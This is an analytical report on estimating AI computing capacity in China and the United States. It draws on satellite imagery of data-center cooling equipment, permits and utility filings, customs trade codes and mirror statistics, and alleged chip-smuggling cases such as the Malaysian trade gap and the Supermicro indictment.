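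China's supercomputers have become harder to track. Chinese institutions were once enthusiastic participants in the TOP500 list, but Jack Dongarra, one of its co-founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines amid rising tensions and American export controls. On the November 2025 list, the fastest known Chinese system was below 0.1 EFLOPS, though Dongarra and others thought China probably had faster ones.

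China held first place in June 2026 for the first time since 2017. The Stack (2026) reports that LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 EFLOPS on Linpack. The machine uses only ordinary processors (CPUs), so its ranking reveals little about China's supply of AI chips. The ranking also doesn't show how many other machines remain undeclared, because owners can submit one system and withhold another.

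### No American total

The United States publishes no national figure for AI computing power. According to The Star, this is because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. Private ownership doesn't fully explain the absence, because governments regularly collect confidential data from companies and publish only the total.

The Biden administration took a step in that direction with Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. It required owners of large computing clusters to tell the government where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. The provisional threshold for reporting was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center, with fast connections between the machines.

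The American threshold is 100 EFLOPS in the Chinese unit. The order did not specify a number format, so this could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit. Shanghai reported 100 EFLOPS for the entire city in July 2025. CAICT's report discusses local AI centers of around 0.1 EFLOPS, a thousandth of the American threshold. The American rule would have identified the few sites most important for training leading models, but it would have missed much of the country's computing power.

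After a pilot survey, BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters above the threshold and on their plans for the following six months. BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. The law allows companies to request confidentiality, so officials might have received the data without publishing a total. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final version of the rule.

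## Permits, power records and satellite images

China's official total doesn't identify individual sites, and the United States has no such total, but outsiders can look for the data centers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

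### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure each site. They learn of most sites from company announcements, news stories, other databases or social media. Sometimes they can find a site from just the name of its county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land on Google Earth and found a group of large buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Chinese substations are harder to recognize because many are inside buildings, with only the cables visible.

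On a sharp image, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, the researchers can count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Epoch AI compared the fans and dimensions of hundreds of cooling products with their rated capacity, so a count of units gives an estimate of IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

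The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems by 1.74 to account for ordinary processors, memory and networking. Each Blackwell chip in these systems is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 48,000 chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. Unless a company has disclosed the model, Epoch AI assumes the building has whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

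The researchers date construction by comparing images taken over time. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and they show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. The researchers buy sharper images to see when the cooling equipment arrives, and occasionally use drone video or thermal images to check whether a site is running.

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or 71 to 140 megawatts for a site estimated at 100 megawatts. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure, but this is a lenient test because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same cases. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts,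 far too much for a building of its size, because the site's equipment was air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

The method doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The Trainium2 estimate, which started from two Amazon campuses, fell by almost half after Amazon's own announcement.

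IT power refers to capacity, and actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A chip count estimated from an electricity bill would therefore be lower than one estimated from the cooling equipment.

### What American permits and utility filings disclose

American local governments often put their permits online. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though it is increasingly lower at the largest AI sites. Applications may also contain blueprints, an address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

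Permits are even more informative when a developer builds its own gas-fired power plant. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found that air permits often list the turbines' models and capacities. It compiled a list of 59 data center projects with their own power generation and used satellite images to check which were under construction.

Analysts get the best results by combining records. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI used land use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Analysts need several kinds of evidence for Prometheus because it combines weatherproof tents, rented space and Meta's usual buildings.

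Utility filings show demand for power earlier than satellite images do. A regulated utility that wants to build power plants for a new customer generally has to ask a state commission for approval and explain why it needs them. For example, Entergy Louisiana's application for Meta's Hyperion site described three gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. An analyst could use that figure to estimate the project's scale before the site had any cooling equipment to count in satellite images.

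Requests to connect to the grid are much weaker evidence. A developer may ask several utilities for power for one project and build it in only one place, or not at all. By the end of 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 200 gigawatts from large new users, most of them data centers. That is more than three times the 56 gigawatts that Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give as the capacity of all American data centers by the end of 2026.

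### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world by computing power. It belongs to SpaceX, which merged with xAI, the Elon Musk AI company that built it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines satellite images with SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with the stock market regulator before first selling shares to the public. The table's data on chips and server power come from the S-1.

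| Stage complete | Nvidia chips added | Server power added | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 | 220 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 220,000 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Epoch AI multiplied the server power by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives (210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 megawatts. Each of the 440,000 chips counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents. The most widely quoted estimate for an American site therefore depends on a company's own chip count. The images are used mainly to date the stages and check that count.

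The check worked well for the first stage. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 and calculated that they could cool about 110,000 GB200 chips. SpaceX later gave the same number of chips.

The June 2026 figure is less certain. The S-1 described the last 220,000 chips as the next phase of expansion, so Epoch AI had to judge from images whether SpaceX had completed it. The site had enough cooling equipment for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough turbines for about 900, both below 946 megawatts. If it was running 850 megawatts, it held about 1 million H100e. Even with all the chillers in place, some of the racks may not have arrived yet.

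The power comes from gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. Public records on them were incomplete because the state's environmental regulator treated the first turbines as temporary and let xAI run them for up to 12 months without an air permit. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* quotes the local newspaper The Daily Memphian on the company's longer-term plans, which were described in documents obtained under the Mississippi Public Records Act.

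The permit for xAI's gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, did not match the reported number of turbines at any stage. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that the regulator issued the permit in early 2026 for 41 turbines with a total of 1.2 gigawatts, when roughly 20 were already running. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026) put the number running at up to 27. Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* (2026) reported that there were 46 turbines without permits by May. The regulator said that xAI had added 19 of them since 25 March.

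Images and opponents of the project provided some of the missing information. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* used images from 13 May 2026 to estimate that Colossus 2 had about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.4 times IT power at sites not run by hyperscalers. At that ratio, 1,300 megawatts could support about 930 megawatts of IT power if none of the turbines were spares.

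The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) alleged in a federal lawsuit that xAI installed and began operating 27 turbines between August and December 2025. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, has published thermal drone footage of turbines running. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reported on 3 November that the court had refused SpaceX's request to dismiss the case. If the case continues, SpaceX may have to hand over operating records that are not in any permit application.

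### What American developers keep secret

Developers often hide who is behind a project until construction starts. A company called MZX Tech runs the Southaven turbines, and Baxtel's *xAI* reports that xAI bought the land for Colossus 2 through an affiliate named CTC Properties. Meta used a subsidiary named Laidley LLC for Hyperion. Searching property or permit records for the parent company's name would miss such entries.

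Many developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that most of the Virginia localities he examined had signed them. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centers used, then released them about a year later. Water use helps outsiders estimate how much heat a site produces, so disputes like this can delay those estimates.

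The terms of companies' electricity contracts are harder to obtain. In Louisiana, the public could read why Entergy wanted to build the plants for Hyperion, but the contract with Meta's subsidiary was confidential. Such contracts can include the schedule by which a customer's demand will rise, which would help an analyst estimate when chips will arrive.

Satellite images can show a finished building despite this secrecy, but they can't show who rents the chips inside. SpaceX, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, but Epoch AI does not give their shares. It notes that the arrangement for a given data center is often secret.

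### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100e and its IT power at 170 megawatts. No Chinese equivalent of the S-1 covers this site, so the estimate has to draw on more kinds of evidence than the one for Colossus 2.

| Input | Value | Basis |
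|---|---|---|
| IT power capacity of four buildings | 286 MW | cooling equipment in satellite images |
| Buildings running in August 2026 | three | moving fans, water vapor, parked cars |
| Opening of the fourth building | late December 2026 | a local completion notice, plus three months to install servers |
| Share of rack space in use | about 76% | reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area |
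| Chips in the three running buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs | IT power and estimated Huawei sales four months before each opening |
| Capacity of a further building, due in 2028 | 100,000 chips | a published report |

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) left out the buildings in the northern zone because they have few cooling towers and were therefore assumed to hold ordinary servers.

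Epoch AI also had to check which of the remaining buildings were in use. In one satellite image, colored "ghosts" surround the fans of several cooling towers. The satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan appears in several positions. Another image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. The fourth building was structurally complete but showed no such signs of use. A local government announcement from around 23 September reported that the building's "completion acceptance filing" was done, and Epoch AI added three months to that date for installing the servers.

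The published figures fit together as follows:

- 286 MW × 76% = about 217 MW for all four buildings (Epoch AI gives 216 MW)
- 216 MW − 46 MW for the fourth building = 170 MW
- 170 MW ÷ about 1.5 kW per chip = 113,000 chips
- 105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.32 = about 82,000 H100e, close to the published 81,000

The occupancy rate is the weakest of these inputs that simple arithmetic can test. It covers a whole district, and Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier. The site would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full and 53,000 at half occupancy. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, which is much wider than the range for IT power alone or the uncertainty at Colossus 2, where the company has stated how many chips it has.

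Horinger also isn't an independent check on Huawei's output. Cottier and Bye note that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which makes their estimate plausible. But they inferred the chip type from the same sales estimates, and the images of Horinger would look the same if Huawei had made far fewer 910Cs.

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger but less than six times as much IT power. Blackwell chips deliver roughly 2.5 times as many H100 equivalents per megawatt as Huawei's, so comparing the two sites by electricity alone would overstate the Chinese site's relative computing power by a factor of about 2.5.

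Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger cost $6.4 billion is weak evidence of how much China is investing. Epoch AI assumes a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, regardless of which chips a data center uses. About two thirds of that is for servers and networking, which works out to $54,000 per H100e at Horinger. Huawei's reported revenue and estimated output imply that the chips alone cost $14,000 to $21,000 per H100e. The other server parts and networking add to that, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Construction may also be cheaper in China.

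### Chinese approvals and tenders

Chinese projects also leave records, because developers register investments with local planning authorities, large projects need an energy review, and state-owned companies put equipment out to tender. An energy review notice may include a project's expected annual electricity use. One billion kilowatt-hours a year, for instance, is an average of 114 megawatts. Tenders can be more specific than any American permit, because they may list the model and number of servers.

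In July 2025, Bloomberg used such documents to investigate data centers planned in the deserts of western China. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai that would together use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which American rules barred from China at the time. One complex in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, accounted for about 70% of the planned computing power. The energy company Nyocor planned to install 250 H100 servers, or about 2,000 chips, and lease them to Infinigence AI.

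The 115,000 chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, but the documents show only what the developers intended to install, not how they would get the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted China could obtain so many. Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site at Yiwu. Some coverage presented the plan as fact. Asia Business Daily used the headline *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although the article itself questions whether China can get them.

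Local plans can far exceed what exists. Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power in official statistics, or about 280,000 H100e, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). Operating projects made up only 7.46% of the region's planned investment in computing. Adding up approvals there would therefore overstate investment in operating projects by a factor of about 13.

The largest plans may have no public documents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* summarizes a Bloomberg story, based on anonymous sources, about a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and neither the chip model nor the number of chips is known, so the plan can't yet be included in a count of installed chips.

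### What the databases cover

Epoch AI's first large attempt to count sites was a database of GPU clusters with over 500 entries, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In early 2025 it covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. The United States accounted for about 75% of the computing power in the database and China for 15%, though American clusters were easier to find.

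The newer database, which includes satellite images, covers fewer sites than the older one but far more computing power. In September 2026 it had 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world total. By 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the computing power at the listed sites with its estimate of all the chips sold, so the interval reflects uncertainty in both.

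Other databases use different standards. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) separates chips that are running from those that owners are installing or have only announced. In mid-2026 it counted 100,128 Nvidia GB200s and GB300s as deployed worldwide, less than 5% of the total it tracked. Epoch AI puts 440,000 at Colossus 2 alone, evidently because it uses a looser test for "deployed". SemiAnalysis has a more extensive database, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it sells the data to companies, so outsiders can't easily check it.

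Chinese totals from such databases are lower bounds, because they include only what researchers have found. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis track more than 1,000 data centers in China, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts for AI and other uses. They report that published estimates of this capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant, ByteDance, occupies about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all its space. ByteDance and several of the largest landlords are not publicly traded, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Epoch AI focuses on large sites and acknowledges that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

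The known sites are a small part of the total. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's at Wuhu and a campus at Ulanqab owned by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the Ulanqab campus at 123,000 H100e. If Wuhu equals Horinger, the three sites hold about 285,000 H100e, or 13% of the 2.21 million that China officially reported for June 2026.

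A minimum count of sites doesn't necessarily give a minimum for computing power, because the estimate for an individual site can be too high. It can also be too low if the chips are not the ones that Epoch AI assumes. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI assumes that all the chips are Ascend 910Cs and names ByteDance as their possible owner. ByteDance has also bought many Nvidia chips, and satellite images of the cooling towers would not show which kind is inside. If the building's 221 megawatts powered Nvidia Blackwells instead, with the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would hold about 260,000 H100e, more than twice the published figure.

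## Customs records of chips and servers

Customs records offer another way to trace Nvidia's chips, which have to cross at least one border to reach a Chinese data center. At each border, a trader declares the goods' value, origin or destination, and product code to customs. Governments add up the declarations and publish the totals, usually every month.

### Why the codes don't isolate AI chips

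Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, an international list that gives each type of product a six-digit code, to which countries can add digits for their own purposes. The current version dates from 2022, before the AI boom, and none of its codes covers AI chips alone. Processors for AI data centers share the code 8542.31 with processors for washing machines. Broader chip totals are even less informative. James (2026), in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, notes that the average chip China exported in the first half of 2026 was worth about a dollar. An H200 AI chip costs at least 20,000 times as much.

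The United States has its own ten-digit code for graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips. But economists at the Federal Reserve found that imports under this code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest this may be because most of the chips arrive on graphics cards or inside servers, which have other codes.

Chips in general show the same pattern. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts America's reported chip imports at only $40 billion. Together with domestic production, that accounts for about half of the chips the country uses. Reported chip imports were still only $39 billion in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026). By contrast, the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the category that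 includes servers, in just the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026).

A typical Nvidia chip starts as a die that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Another manufacturer mounts the finished chip on a board, and a third puts the board into a server, often in Taiwan or Mexico. The code depends on how far assembly has got when the chip crosses a border:

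| What crosses the border | Code | Other goods with the same code |
|---|---|---|
| A processor on its own | 8542.31 | processors and controllers of all kinds |
| A server board that carries AI chips | 8471.80 | various other computer units |
| A graphics card | 8473.30 | gaming cards, computer parts |
| A complete server | 8471.50 | ordinary servers |

If all the assembly is done in Taiwan, the chip may appear in trade records only once, inside a server shipped to the buyer. If a Mexican factory assembles the server, the chip appears twice, first when it enters Mexico and again when the server goes to the United States. Some parts may cross the American border twice. In *Much more than microchips*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) describes Mexico as both a major source of American AI-related imports and a destination for American AI-related exports.

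Countries also code the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes that begin with 847. American customs put most of it under complete servers, while Taiwan put more under each of the other two codes than American customs did. The Federal Reserve economists therefore add the three codes together, which removes the disagreement, but the total still includes ordinary servers and gaming cards.

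Trade before the boom gives a rough idea of how much of the total is ordinary equipment. According to Federal Reserve (2026) data tables, world imports under the three codes were $24 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February. In the first half of 2025 they averaged $45 billion a month. If trade in ordinary equipment had stayed at its early 2022 level, it would have made up about half of the 2025 total.

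### From customs values to national shares

In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. These are shares by location, whereas the 71% that Epoch AI attributes to five American hyperscalers is a share by owner and includes chips in their foreign data centers.

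In simplified form, a calculation of this kind looks like this:

H100e added = (imports − exports − ordinary equipment) ÷ price per H100e + domestic production

Subtracting exports matters most for trading hubs. Hong Kong imported $219.3 billion of chips in 2024, more than the $199.8 billion that mainland China imported, although it has few factories that could use them. Its largest source was the mainland. As AEI points out, United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate, so a chip that moves from one to the other counts as an export. Adding up their imports without subtracting this trade counts many chips twice. H200s that pass through an American laboratory on their way to China can be double-counted in the same way.

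A country's share of spending can be several times its share of computing power, because the price per H100e varies between chips. If China imported $10 billion of H20s and the United States imported $80 billion of B200 systems, China would account for 11% of the spending but only 2% of the computing power at Epoch AI's average prices for 2024. Prices also change over time. James reports a 96% rise in the value of China's chip exports, some of which came from higher memory prices. AI servers contain a lot of memory too, so anyone who used last year's prices to estimate chip imports would mistake some of the price increase for additional chips.

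An error in the deduction for ordinary equipment distorts the estimate for AI servers most where they are a small part of the total. If ordinary servers make up 80% of a country's imports under these codes and the estimator assumes 70%, the estimate for AI servers will be 50% too high. Where ordinary servers make up 20%, the same ten-point error makes the estimate only 12.5% too high.

Customs records don't cover chips that stay in the country where they were made. In China these are mostly Huawei's, so the estimate of China's share, about 10%, relies partly on the same leaks and analysts' reports as other estimates for Huawei. The highest and lowest estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI counts worldwide up to the end of that year. The estimate of the American share depends much less on domestic production, because most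 American-designed chips come from Taiwan.

The customs figures for lawful imports rise and fall with events much as one would expect. Chinese imports under the three codes rose sharply in early 2025 and fell in the second quarter, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. The Federal Reserve economists attribute the rise to companies buying early and the fall to geopolitical tensions and export restrictions.

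### Mirror statistics and the Malaysian gap

The exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment, so researchers can compare the two records, known as mirror statistics. The records seldom match exactly, but a large gap can indicate a false declaration.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made this comparison for servers in 2024 and 2025:

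- China's recorded imports from Malaysia: $3.8 billion
- Malaysia's recorded exports to China: $0.6 billion
- gap: $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

China thus recorded more than six times as much trade as Malaysia did. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction because the buyer in China had less to fear from declaring the servers honestly than the sender did. The sender has to get around American export controls and, since 2025, a Malaysian permit requirement for shipments of American AI chips.

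There are also several innocent explanations for such gaps, and they differ in how much they could account for.

**Valuation.** Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually leave them out. Servers are expensive for their weight, so freight and insurance add little to their value. Even a 10% markup would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion.

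Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but over two years such delays affect only the shipments at the start and end of the period. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a delay of a few weeks could not plausibly explain a gap of $3.2 billion.

Differences in coding may contribute to the gap. If Malaysia recorded the goods as computer parts and China recorded them as servers, both countries would have counted them. The American and Taiwanese figures for July 2025 show that such mismatches happen on a large scale. Comparing trade under all three computer codes, instead of servers alone, would show how much of the gap these mismatches explain.

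**Transit and origin.** Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Hong Kong who resells them in Shenzhen, China records an import from Malaysia, and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would show whether this trade was large enough to explain the gap.

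The rule on origin also complicates the argument that servers were smuggled. A server assembled in Taiwan should count as Taiwanese in China's statistics even if it passed through Malaysia. The $3.8 billion therefore consists of servers made in Malaysia, servers whose importers gave the wrong origin, or both.

Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That cautious wording seems right, because coding and transit could each account for a substantial part of the gap. The effects of valuation and timing are too small to matter.

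Malaysian customs officers have found shipments that would create such a gap. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers with AI chips, listed as computer parts, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, between two Asian countries, that the senders had declared as electric components. Adding the three computer codes together would probably have captured the shipment listed as computer parts, but not the one declared as electric components. The two shipments were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap, and both were seized after the period that Juniewicz studied.

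If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, they would contain between 72,000 and 105,000 H100 or H200 chips, at roughly $30,000 to $44,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. That is 11% to 16% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Most of the rest would have had to take other routes or enter China under false descriptions that the comparison misses.

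TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports, from Taiwanese government data, that Malaysia imported $4.9 billion of graphics processors in 2024 and $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025. The surge led to suspicions of smuggling, but Malaysia was also building data centers. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, it would account for only 28% of those imports. The other chips may have stayed in Malaysia or left without appearing correctly in either country's records.

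Records of individual shipments can identify the traders, unlike national totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one server with eight chips. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount, because it examined a six-month window of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

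### What each government publishes

Customs statistics are among the most up-to-date public records on computing power, and China's are no slower than America's:

| Government | Useful detail | Example of how soon figures were public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | ten-digit codes, including one for graphics processors | first half of 2026: by 28 August |
| China | imports by product and country | first half of 2026, headline totals: by 14 July |
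| Taiwan | exports by product and destination | April 2025: by 12 May |
| Malaysia | monthly trade totals, exports by destination | December 2025: on 20 January |

The Malaysian date comes from the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026). The American, Chinese and Taiwanese dates are those of news reports that used the figures, so the governments may have published the figures earlier.

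Hong Kong publishes its own trade statistics, which list re-exports separately from locally made goods, so researchers can trace some of the chips that pass through the city. Because these statistics are separate from the mainland's, the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong are absent from the mainland's import figures. At Epoch AI's prices for 2025, they would be worth between $13 billion and $18 billion, enough to stand out in Hong Kong's imports.

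International databases make countries easier to compare, but they are slower than national statistics and leave out important detail. In June 2026 the World Trade Atlas was still using data for 2024. Its source also has no separate entry for Taiwan, whose exports appear under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). Anyone studying AI chips therefore needs Taiwan's own statistics, but reports of these can disagree. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts them at $1.9 billion, though both cite the same Taiwanese agency. They may have selected different codes, or the agency may have revised its data.

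American customs records could become more specific. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, narrowly targets advanced AI products. Imports for American data centers are exempt, so customs officers now need to know which goods contain advanced AI chips and where they are going. If the government published the value of the exempt imports, outsiders would have a much better measure of AI chips entering the country than the general server code provides.

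China has continued to release sensitive import data, even though it helps foreigners look for smuggling. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* uses Chinese customs data to show that in 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia. The Malaysian figure was more than double that of 2024. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34%, to about $2 billion.

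China's import data may become less accurate, even if the government keeps publishing it, because Beijing's limits on H200 imports give Chinese buyers their own reason to misdescribe servers. If both the sender and the buyer declare a server as electric components, the two countries' records will agree, so comparing them will not reveal the shipment.

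## Estimating the chips smuggled into China

When smugglers take an Nvidia chip into China, Nvidia's accounts show an ordinary sale to a customer in another country, and the Chinese company that ends up with the chip has little reason to report it. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures could account for at most a sixth of the estimated total. Researchers therefore start from the known cases and guess how many others there are.

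Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the most detailed public model of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically reached China, not those that Chinese companies use legally abroad.

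### Indictments, reporters and sellers

Every smuggled chip is first diverted from the lawful supply chain and then resold to a user in China, and each step leaves its own evidence.

Evidence of diversion comes mostly from American indictments and investigative journalism. An indictment may give dates, values and chip models, but these are allegations, and the amounts are often vague. Both kinds also become public late. The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed in 2024, and in another case it held up shipments to a suspect buyer long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

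Evidence of resale is easier to find because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts. Sellers advertise online, and reporters can contact them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, many of which sold dozens of chips a month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11 vendors. One said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

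The Financial Times reported the largest figure, more than $1 billion of AI chips smuggled into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of the total.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 has 12 entries, ranging from a college student with six A100s to an alleged conspiracy worth billions of dollars. Together they total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e) make up almost 90% of the computing power.

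In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. They were co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in the Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Supermicro points out that it is not a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three men.

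Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

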